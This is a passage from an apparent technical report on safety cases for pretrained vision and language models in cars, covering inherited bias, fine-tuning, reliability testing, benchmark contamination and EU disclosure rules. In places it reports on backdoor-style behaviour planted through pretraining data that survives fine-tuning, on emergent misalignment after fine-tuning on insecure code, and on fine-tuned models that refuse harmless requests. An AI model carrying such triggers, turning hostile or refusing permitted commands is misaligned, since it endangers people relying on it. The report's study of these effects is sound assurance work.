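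Salman and colleagues also looked for cues that nobody had deliberately planted. They took a network trained on ImageNet, which associated a round yellow shape with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with wire fences, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten classes include neither object. When they pasted a yellow circle or a chain pattern onto the test images, the fine-tuned network's predictions shifted, but a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not sensitive to either cue. Yellow circles and wire fences are both common beside roads, and a data requirement for a road-sign detector would be unlikely to mention either. Salman and colleagues also found that behaviour deliberately planted in a model through its pretraining data can survive fine-tuning.

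### How much fine-tuning data it takes

Inherited cues do not always last. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained a network to classify faces as men or women so that it would be strongly biased before fine-tuning. They trained three less biased networks on other features, such as whether the person wore a hat. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 new tasks, such as detecting earrings or bags under the eyes, and compared how often each network wrongly reported the feature in women and in men.

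The biased starting point widened the gap between women and men in 4 of the 11 tasks and made no difference in the other 7. Models were more likely to inherit the bias when the feature was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to see than gender. The choice of starting point stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

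Wang and Russakovsky could also correct the bias by choosing the fine-tuning images carefully. In one case, a modest change to the correlation with gender in those images nearly halved the bias without reducing performance. They conclude that developers can usually take the pretrained model that performs best, as long as they curate the fine-tuning data.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because Salman's team froze layers. That is part of the explanation, but the network in the dog experiment stayed sensitive to people even when all its layers were retrained. The fine-tuning images in that experiment contained no people, so they could not correct this sensitivity, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's images contained both men and women. The experiments suggest that fine-tuning can remove an unwanted cue if engineers train every layer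 on enough images in which relying on the cue would give the wrong answer.

But engineers can collect such images only if they know what the cue is. Wang and Russakovsky knew the cue was gender because they had put it there. An integrator that can't see the pretraining data has to guess, and DR1 to DR5 won't help much, because they describe the car's roads and not the provider's photographs. A wrong guess may do more harm than no guess. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a test on pictures of cars that had two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. Correction methods that relied on a language model to name the cue did worse than a simple classifier with no correction.

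The strongest evidence against worrying about inheritance from the starting model comes from Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*. They measured social biases, such as gender and skin tone bias, in 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They then used each version to build models that caption images and answer questions about them, and measured the biases again. Across 28 combinations of measures and attributes, they found no consistent relationship between the bias of the starting model and the bias of the finished one. The models' internal representations had also become more alike after the new training, which may be why the starting point mattered so little.

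This is reassuring about choosing between versions of CLIP, but less so about inheritance in general, because a correlation can only pick up differences between the models. If all 29 had learned the same bias from similar web data, every finished model could have inherited it and the correlation would still be zero. The study also concerns captions and answers, and a safety engineer would want the same experiment repeated for missed road signs.

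### When fine-tuning causes the problem

The integrator also has to show that fine-tuning doesn't damage a previously sound model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that even a carefully chosen data set has incidental properties that come from how it was collected. If such a property always accompanies the task, the model may learn both, and then show the property on inputs unlike any in the data set.

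In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, including requests for personal advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. The 2026 paper explains it as a kind of shortcut, in which the model learns a broad trait that happens to fit the narrow examples. It also proposes a way to identify that trait and keep fine-tuning from strengthening it. This method reduced bias on three data sets without impairing performance on the task.

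An integrator could run into this without using any bad data. For example, a car maker might fine-tune a language model on spoken commands recorded on a closed test track, where it was always safe to obey the driver at once. The examples could all be relevant and correctly labelled, and the dataset could be balanced across types of command. The model might still learn to obey at once in general, including when the driver asks it to turn across oncoming traffic. Checking the data against its requirements would not reveal this problem unless someone had thought to require examples of commands that the car should refuse or delay.

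Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight publicly shared, fine-tuned versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the original on 15 public benchmarks. In their results, "safety" means refusing harmful requests, which is different from product safety. The table shows how many points each model lost, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Safety | General knowledge and reasoning |
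|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (raw base model) | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | 5.4 |
| Mean | 4.9 | 9.5 |

The average safety loss of 4.9 points overstates the effect of fine-tuning. It includes the raw base model, which the provider had not yet trained to follow instructions, so that model never had the safety behaviour it appears to have lost. Without it, the average falls to 3.1. Han and Takahashi also deliberately included some models that people had made less safe on purpose, so the figures don't show what a typical integrator should expect.

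The scores for general knowledge and reasoning are more worrying for an integrator. All eight models did worse than the original, most by a wide margin, including models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes such as writing code. An integrator that tested only the new task would not notice the decline. If its product depended on some other ability of the original model, such as understanding an unusually worded command, the integrator would have to test that too.

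The results also varied between model families. Four fine-tuned relatives of another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no loss of safety on average. Their main problem was that they refused more harmless requests. Such refusals are irritating in a chatbot, but in the Talk2Drive trial a refusal meant that the car did not get the command to stop.

### Why not train from scratch?

An integrator could avoid inheriting anything from a pretrained model by training only on its own data, as the SMIRK team did. All the training data would then be open to inspection and the data argument would be complete, but the detector might well be worse.

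In Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, networks trained from scratch were fairer than the pretrained ones but much less accurate when images were scarce. They matched the pretrained networks' accuracy only when trained on the full set of about 130,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky also cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that pretrained networks were more robust and better at estimating their own uncertainty, even where training from scratch gave equal accuracy. MLR2 requires the road-sign detector to be robust, so this benefit bears directly on safety.

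Pretraining may even reduce some biases. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), fine-tuned networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch and seemed to rely slightly less on where in the image something appears. Their advantage in accuracy was largest on the data sets where position best predicted the class. This could matter for the road-sign detector, whose images come from Germany, where most signs are on the right-hand side of the road. The car will drive in Britain, where most are on the left. A detector trained only on the German images might learn to rely on signs being on the right.

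An assessor who rejected every pretrained model because its training data are unknown could therefore approve a detector that has a tidier safety case but is more likely to miss a stop sign.

### A small detector and a general model

The argument from fine-tuning data is strongest when the integrator retrains every layer of a small detector on many images. The road-sign developers had about 41,600 development images in 43 classes, an average of roughly 970 per class. That is within the range of 512 to 4,096 images in which the inherited bias faded in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments. Faces and road signs are different enough that this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the developers had enough data to overwrite many, though perhaps not all, inherited cues.

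The support also varies across the ODD. It is strongest for common conditions, such as speed-limit signs on clear days, weaker for heavy rain, where the developers had few real images, and very limited for snow. In heavy rain and snow, the detector's behaviour depends more on what the truck's network had already learned.

For a large general model with a light fine-tune, the argument supports much less. Suppose an integrator trains a small set of added weights on a few hundred driving commands and leaves the provider's weights fixed. The integrator can show that those commands are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. But the model's knowledge of English, its interpretation of "pull over" and its tendency to refuse all came from the provider. The data argument therefore supports trust in the adaptation, but the integrator needs other evidence for nearly everything else the model does.

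### How to strengthen the argument

The most useful addition is a comparison with a second detector, which the integrator trains from scratch on the same images. This detector serves as a control, as the network trained only on CIFAR-10 did for Salman and colleagues, so it does not have to be good enough to use in a car.

Suppose the integrator suspects that yellow lights near a sign confuse its detector. It tests both detectors on the same signs with and without a yellow light in the frame, and might get these results:

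| | Signs missed without the light | Signs missed with the light | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Detector trained from scratch | 8% | 9% | 1 point |

The fine-tuned detector is at least as good as the control in both conditions, so the integrator should keep it. But the light affects its score by five points more than it affects the control's, which suggests that the fine-tuned detector inherited the sensitivity. The integrator can add images with yellow lights, retrain every layer and repeat the test. A single overall score would not have shown the problem, because the fine-tuned detector has the better average.

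The integrator can also fine-tune several models from different providers on the same images. Conditions in which the models disagree deserve more tests, even if their overall scores are similar. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the providers may have used much of the same web data. A starting point with a different history, such as the truck's network or one trained in a simulator, makes a better comparison than another version of the same model. The integrator should also compare the models condition by condition, since their overall ranking may not hold in each one. One of the CLIP models that Ramos and colleagues tested for gender bias was the fourth least biased of the 29 overall but the most biased on pictures of guitars.

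Both comparisons work better if the integrator knows which cues to test. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious features inside a frozen image model without retraining it or needing labels for the bias. On two standard benchmarks, suppressing the features it found substantially improved accuracy on the group of images where the model was least accurate. Such a method gives the integrator a list of features to test, drawn from the model itself, which partly makes up for not seeing the provider's photographs, but there is no guarantee that the list is complete.

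To detect damage from fine-tuning, the integrator needs to test the model before and after, including on abilities the fine-tuning did not target. It has to repeat these tests whenever it fine-tunes again. Habli and others at York have proposed "transfer assurance" for components that developers retrain on new or updated data after deployment. An integrator faces a similar task from the start, but someone else made the original component and may have left no safety case to transfer.

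The integrator can use the comparisons as evidence for a new claim in the safety case, that nothing inherited from pretraining causes the detector to violate MLR1 or MLR2. The tests before and after fine-tuning are evidence for a second new claim, that fine-tuning has not impaired any ability the product relies on.

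## Arguing from validation and test data

An integrator could also test the finished road-sign detector on independent images from its own operational design domain and claim that the detector is safe enough because it passed, without making any argument about the training data. The provider's photographs and the integrator's fine-tuning images can affect safety only through what the detector does, which a test measures directly.

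### Validation, verification and test

Machine-learning practitioners and safety engineers use these three words differently.

| Word | In machine learning | In safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Comparing versions of a model during development, for example to choose a learning rate | Checking that the product does what people need in its real setting |
| Verification | Uncommon, except for mathematical proofs about a network | Checking that the product meets its written requirements |
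| Test | The final check, on data kept out of training | Any trial of the product |

ISO/PAS 8800 uses "validation" in two senses. In Hawkins's summary, developers evaluate a trained model on a validation dataset, while safety validation confirms that the AI system meets its safety requirements once it is part of the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues count the validation dataset as development data, because developers use it to build the model.

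When a provider reports 99% accuracy on "validation data", those data may be images that its engineers used to tune the model. The result is then weak evidence of the model's accuracy on new images. The statistical argument needs trials of the finished detector on images that nobody used to develop it.

### How many tests without a failure

You can estimate how often software fails by testing it on a random sample of inputs, even if you don't know how it works, much as a pollster can estimate a candidate's support without knowing how voters made up their minds. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. A faulty program gives the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same input in the same state, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the failures are unpredictable. This applies to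 neural networks as well as hand-written programs.

Let p be the probability that the detector fails on a randomly chosen test. If the tests are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The integrator wants n to be large enough that a detector this bad would have at most a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without failure |
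|---|---|
| Failure probability below 0.05 | 59 |
| Failure probability below 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Failure probability below 0.0001 | 29,956 |

For small p, n is close to 3/p, so claiming a value of p ten times smaller requires about ten times as many tests. The formula does not use training data, which makes the argument attractive to an integrator who cannot see that data.

The 95% confidence level means that a detector worse than claimed would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular detector is good enough also depends on what the integrator had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

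The detector's first safety requirement allows it to miss a stop sign in 5% of frames. The integrator could therefore pick one frame at random from each of 59 signs and accept the detector if it found all 59. But good detectors would often fail this test. One that misses 3% of frames would pass only about 17% of the time. A bigger test can allow some misses. With 1,000 signs, the integrator can accept up to 38 misses at the same confidence, and the 3% detector would pass about 94% of the time.

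*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through a stricter example, in which a stop-sign recogniser must miss fewer than 0.2% of signs. With 100,000 test images and a required confidence of 99.99%, the recogniser may miss at most 148 signs. The limit is below 200, which is 0.2% of 100,000, because a recogniser that doesn't meet the requirement could still miss fewer than 200 signs by chance. Every test image must contain a stop sign, since an image without one can't reveal a miss.

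### Why frames are not separate tests

Counting every frame of test-drive video as a separate test would overstate the evidence. A car approaching at 30 mph records about 180 frames of each sign, so 17 signs would provide more than the 2,995 tests needed for a claim of 0.001.

However, a branch that hides a sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the detector either finds a sign in all of that sign's frames or misses it in all of them. The integrator has then effectively run only 17 tests, and 17 passes support a claim that the failure probability is below about 0.16, not 0.001.

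Real video usually falls somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 3,060 frames are equivalent to about 162 independent tests, which support a claim of just under 2%.

Different signs can also be related, because they stand on the same road or the car filmed them on the same sunny afternoon. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how an assessor's confidence changes when the assessor is not certain that tests are independent. In their example, a monitor decides whether a self-driving car's planned movement is safe. As the monitor passes more tests, the assessor's worst-case confidence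 first rises, then falls and eventually approaches zero. An unreliable monitor could also pass a very long run of tests during a long stretch of easy driving, so another thousand miles on the same motorway may add very little evidence that the monitor is reliable.

### Testing every combination of conditions

A test on randomly chosen signs estimates the average failure rate but contains few examples of rare conditions. To show a failure rate below 5% in each of the BSI example's 1,728 combinations of conditions, the integrator would need 59 images per combination, or 101,952 in total. That is about twice as many as the whole BSI data set contains. Showing a rate below 0.1% in each combination would take more than five million images.

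Even testing with all 101,952 images would not reveal every weakness. If the detector missed exactly 5% of signs in every combination, it would pass all 59 tests by chance in about 84 combinations. An integrator that wants 95% confidence in all the combinations at once needs more tests in each.

### Very high reliability

Butler and Finelli considered aircraft, for which engineers often require a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

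Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six experimental programs as programmers removed their bugs. For one program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Their calculations are much more favourable for a system that receives an input only once a month, because testers can run years of operation in days. Testers cannot compress time in this way for a road-sign detector that processes 30 frames a second.

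*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For the same chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

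The limit these results set depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. People often cite them as if they set one limit for all software, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed one. Faster computers have also made very long simulated tests practical. When such tests can be run, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test oracle (the means of deciding if an answer is right) can be trusted.

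Testers usually check a road-sign detector against human labels, which serve as the test oracle. If one label in 500 is wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to fail about twice in 1,000 tests, so someone has to recheck each apparent failure. It is worse when the labeller and the detector both overlook the same half-hidden sign, because the miss then counts as a pass.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. He adds that people who only follow a standard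 may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

### What prior evidence is worth

A Bayesian assessor can count evidence from outside the tests. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they already believe about the failure rate, and updates it with the results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the chance that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

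((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers a and b describe the prior. Because b is added to t₀, it acts like hours of successful testing that the assessor has already seen. With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives the even chance from the 1,000-hour example.

A good record with the same development process could justify a stronger prior, but less so than one might expect. If a company has used a process n times and succeeded every time, and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good detectors, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the ninth is not good enough. The calculation also assumes that the ninth project resembles the others, and a new pretrained model from a new provider gives clear reason to doubt that.

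It is hard to justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad use, asks for less. It builds on work on how to treat an expert's uncertain claim cautiously, including Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only a confidence c that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering target p₀. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After n tests without failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p is at least:

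c(1 − p₀)ⁿ / (c(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The table applies this to a claim of one failure in 1,000, with an engineering target of one in 10,000.

| Confidence before testing that the detector meets the target | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |

This gives a rough estimate of how much more data the integrator needs when the training data are hidden. Suppose an assessor would be 90% confident after inspecting all the training data, but is only 50% confident when most of them are hidden. The integrator can make up the difference with 2,440 more stop signs, which may well be easier than persuading a provider to share its training data.

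For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same improvement in confidence reduces the number of tests needed from about 3.3 billion to 830 million, but running even 830 million tests is impractical. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that combining good process evidence with good test results helps, but not dramatically.

The 90% figure is the weak point. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that good practice is evidence that software may have no faults, not that its failure rate is below a particular figure. Few people would expect a road-sign detector to have no faults, so the assessor has to rely on expert judgement to derive a number from evidence that the data set is well managed.

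### Test images that the provider has already used

The calculation holds only if the model has not learned from the test images. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) measured how often public test images also appear in training sets. They used CLIP to convert each image into a list of numbers, then searched for close matches between test sets and training sets, including LAION, a collection of about 400 million images from the web. Every benchmark they examined had images in the pretraining sets. Exact copies usually made up less than 3% of a test set and near-copies up to 7%, and together they made up at most 10%.

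These figures are probably too low, because the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false matches. In a trial, their search found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the copies they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or changed in similar ways. They also found that leaked images usually raised a model's score, even when the images were only near-copies.

If the detector always succeeds on leaked images, and these make up a share s of the test set, then:

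failure rate on new images = measured failure rate / (1 − s)

If s is 10%, a measured rate of 1.8% becomes 2% after correction. If s is 90%, a measured rate of 0.2% also becomes 2%. An integrator that cannot search the pretraining data doesn't know which correction applies.

A respected public benchmark can lose its value, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a test for coding models. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an automated grader runs tests on each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described it as "increasingly contaminated", because models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.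 By September 2026, Epoch AI had labeled the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

New, private photographs avoid most of this problem. CLIP's developers found overlaps of up to 21.5% between their training data and existing test sets, but none with synthetic sets or sets created after their data collection ended. New photographs of old signs may still resemble the training data, because the provider may have trained on street-level pictures of the same junctions. The integrator can look for this effect by comparing results for old signs with results for recently installed ones.

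Private images also stop being valid test data if the integrator fine-tunes the detector on the ones it failed, because those images are then development data. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure afterwards can show that it hasn't. The integrator should therefore restart the count of failure-free tests from zero, with new signs.

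### Tests that match the road

The test images must also follow the operational profile. AMLAS verification data do not, because the verification team deliberately collects difficult cases.

Suppose that 2% of stop signs on the car's routes are in fog, and that the detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog. It would miss about 1.4% of signs on the road, but 10.5% on a verification set where half the signs are in fog. The integrator can weight the results by how common each condition is on the road, but this requires good estimates of those frequencies. Alternatively, it can collect a random set to estimate the failure rate and a difficult set to find weaknesses.

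Nor will the car always stay within the conditions that the tests represent. It may cross a border, or the government may redesign the sign. Kläs and colleagues include this by assuming that the detector fails every time it is outside its intended scope:

overall failure probability ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_test is the upper limit on the failure probability that the tests support, and p_out is the probability of being out of scope. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating p_out from fleet records and expert judgement, and letting the estimate grow over time. If p_out is 0.0005, the tests have to support a limit of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002, and the permitted number of misses in 100,000 images falls from 148 to a little over 100. If p_out reaches 0.002, it equals the entire permitted failure probability, so no test result can support the target.

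Records from real driving match the profile better than a planned test does, but they may lack detail. Salako and Muhammad call this detail the fidelity of operational data, and ask what happens if a log records that the monitor made an error but not whether the error was a false alarm or a missed danger.

Not knowing the type of error makes no difference if there were no errors, but it can matter greatly after a single one. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. By the same style of calculation, an assessor who does not know the type needs about a thousandth as many. The less detailed record therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though both calculations are meant to be cautious.

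With a weaker prior, an assessor who knows the type of failure can never regain confidence. If they cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never raise a false alarm, one false alarm is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not good. The numbers in the example are illustrative and far beyond any road test. But an integrator can act on the finding with little effort by logging missed signs and false detections separately, along with the images needed to check them.

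### Updates

Test results describe one version of a model in one environment. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions. They count further training or a new decision threshold as a significant update.

An integrator that uses a model through an interface may have to repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model, using new inputs if the provider could have trained on the old ones. Changes on the road are harder to notice, and the integrator has to look for them after release.

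### Models that pass the same test

Two detectors with equal test scores can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained models that differed only in their random seed. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test data but varied much more on harder tests, such as photographs of the retina from a type of camera not in the training data.

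The road-sign developers face the same problem, because they train many candidate models and several may meet MLR1 and MLR2. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of five models that all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten object classes, but each is best at a different class. The best choice may change when the car drives from the countryside into a city.

Coding models provide newer evidence that results that pass the same test can differ in ways that matter to users. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed code changes that SWE-bench's automated grader had marked as correct, and would have rejected many of them. The maintainers covered only three projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems, but they were judging whether the code was fit for their own software.

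The zero-failure bound still holds. If the tests are a random sample of the road, passing all 2,995 supports the claim of 0.001, whatever the detector learned during training. But the bound applies only to the average. Suppose a detector misses every stop sign in some condition that affects one sign in 10,000, such as low sun behind fresh snow. A random sample of 2,995 signs has a 74% chance of containing no such sign. In that case, the detector would pass if it made no other errors, and the claim would be true, but anyone who drove in that condition would be in serious danger.

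Equal test scores are even less informative if conditions on the road change. Two detectors that both find 99% of today's signs may rely on different features, so one could miss a new sign design that the other finds. The integrator can look for such differences by running several detectors that passed the test, such as models from different providers, on unusual images and checking where they disagree.

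### Whether AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 accept tests alone

AMLAS treats test results as central but not sufficient on their own. If an integrator has excellent test results and no account of the pretraining data, the main claim has strong support, but the accompanying confidence argument has a gap.

The verification stage also asks for more than a good score. The safety case must show:

- that the verification work was sufficiently independent of development, by an amount that depends on how critical the model is
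- that the tests cover a sufficient range of conditions in the operating environment
- that the test platform is representative of the one in the product.

A project may also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has some property. This requires the weights but not the training data, so many integrators can use it. Its results can be hard to relate to real driving conditions. Hawkins and colleagues note that a proof may show that a network's output for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but this is little evidence of how well the network performs in rain.

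ISO/PAS 8800 requires verification to provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, as well as "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". According to Hawkins, test cases should come from methods such as analysing the requirements, checking boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. These methods are meant to find faults, and none produces a random sample, so a project that follows them still needs a separate random test to use the zero-failure bound.

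Random tests can show that a model meets a numerical requirement, but they provide much less confidence that it has no unintended functionality. Salman and colleagues found that behaviour planted in a model through its pretraining data can survive fine-tuning. For example, a detector might ignore any stop sign with a particular sticker on it. No number of tests on real roads will reveal this if nobody has yet put that sticker on a sign. Access to the pretraining data would at least let the integrator search for the sticker.

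Because the requirement is for confidence rather than proof, an integrator can still try to meet it without the training data. The integrator could run random tests, test the model on deliberately strange images, examine its weights and add safeguards around it. The more harm an undiscovered behaviour could do, the less willing an assessor should be to accept a high test score in place of this work.

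### How much reliability tests can support

The argument for the requirement of 5% per frame can rest mostly on tests. A car maker could test the detector on one random frame from each of a thousand new signs at modest expense. An assessor would learn more about the detector's average performance from the result than from a well-documented set of training images.

The 5% failure rate per frame is tolerable only because each sign appears in many frames. The safety of the people in the car depends on whether the car misses a sign altogether. The integrator cannot calculate the probability of that by multiplying 5% by itself for every frame, because failures in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. It has to measure the failure rate over whole signs, and the acceptable rate for these is much lower than 5%.

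Suppose a test car passes 20 new stop signs an hour. Supporting a claim that the model misses at most one sign in 1,000 takes about 150 hours of driving without a miss, and one in 10,000 takes about 1,500 hours. Both are feasible for a large company if the model doesn't change during testing, though any miss makes the test longer. At these error rates, prior evidence about the data is useful mainly because it reduces the driving needed.

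Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million would take about 150,000 hours of driving, or 17 years of continuous driving by one car. A fleet could divide the driving, but it might run out of different stop signs, and repeated visits to the same sign are not independent tests. Full access to the training data would not make up for this much missing test evidence either. If the vehicle needs this level of reliability, its designers have to rely less on the detector, for example by also giving the car a map of known stop signs.

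## What the provider can disclose or prove about its training data

An assessor who already has some reason to trust the training data will accept fewer tests, 2,440 fewer in the example above. A provider could supply several kinds of evidence for that trust, from a short description of its data to a cryptographic proof. The table shows how far each kind could support the four data claims about the training images of a pretrained road-sign detector.

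| What the provider offers | Relevance | Completeness | Accuracy | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or data summary | Weakly, by naming sources | No | No | Only between broad subjects |
| Answers under a contract | Yes | For conditions the provider has counted | Only the provider's own estimate | For classes the provider has counted |
| Inspection by a third party | Yes | For a few conditions | Yes, by sampling labels | For common classes |
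| Published data | Yes | For a few conditions | Yes, by sampling labels | For classes that software can find |
| Cryptographic proof | Only if someone vouches for the source | Yes, if the labels are right | No | Yes, if the labels are right |

### Model cards and data summaries

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a short document in which a provider describes a model's purpose, its test results and, usually briefly, its training data. Such brief descriptions of the data are more useful for ruling a model out than for supporting a claim about it. For example, the card for an image model might list 400 million captioned photographs from the public web, with duplicates removed. An integrator could conclude from this that the photographs fail DR1, but could not tell whether any show a stop sign in fog.

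Most large providers disclose little more than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the resources used to build a model, including 20 about data. The average score on these 34 was 9.2 and the median was 6. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored at most three, while IBM scored all 34.

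Part of the fall in scores since 2024 comes from stricter marking, because only nine indicators stayed the same. But some companies did withdraw information, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Open weights also do not imply open data. Among companies that release their weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

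No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports scores on, a result that bears directly on the independence gap.

A provider with full marks could still leave most of a car maker's questions unanswered. The indicators cover the five largest sources of each kind of data and the mix of languages and subject areas, which is too coarse to show how many photographs contain a half-hidden sign.

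The latest edition on the Index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) is from December 2025 and scores models that were their companies' flagships in May 2025. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is newer, but it measures what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects, not about their data. It reports that providers increasingly share information privately. That is bad for the public, but it may suit an integrator, which needs the information only for itself and its assessor.

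### What European law requires from model providers

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document their training data since August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. In the amended text, the European Commission's *Article 53* contains three duties that concern data. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing, and give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities if they ask
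- give companies that intend to build the model into an AI system enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers owe only the second duty to integrators, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum that integrators must receive. Just one of its eleven items concerns data, and it covers the data used for training, testing and validation, "where applicable", including their type, provenance and curation. A provider could arguably comply by writing that its images came from a web crawl and that it filtered out duplicates. It does not have to give quantities or conditions, and it may protect its trade secrets.

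Under the Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary, a provider names the large public data sets it used, lists the 10% of web domains it scraped most heavily, and gives the size of the data in broad bands. An integrator might learn from this that a dashcam video site was among the sources.

Two limits matter for the road-sign detector. First, providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, though they must still publish the summary. A car maker that downloads open weights is therefore owed the least information. Second, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A language model that interprets spoken commands would probably qualify, but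 a network that only draws boxes around objects probably would not, in which case Article 53 gives its users nothing.

### Answers under a contract

An integrator can ask for more than the legal minimum, and for high-risk AI systems the Act requires the two sides to put something in writing. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, paragraph 4, the company responsible for the high-risk system and the third party that supplies a part of it must have a written agreement. It has to specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the first company needs to comply with the Act. (The Act calls that company a provider too, but in the terms used here it is the integrator.)

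The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report from the month before, had already treated models as "components" under the older wording.

The duty does not apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools, services, processes or components "other than general-purpose AI models", so it does apply to suppliers of open general-purpose models. It is less clear whether it applies to the supplier of an open image model that is not general-purpose. The wording of the exception suggests that models are a kind of component, which would exempt the supplier, but the amended first sentence lists models and components separately.

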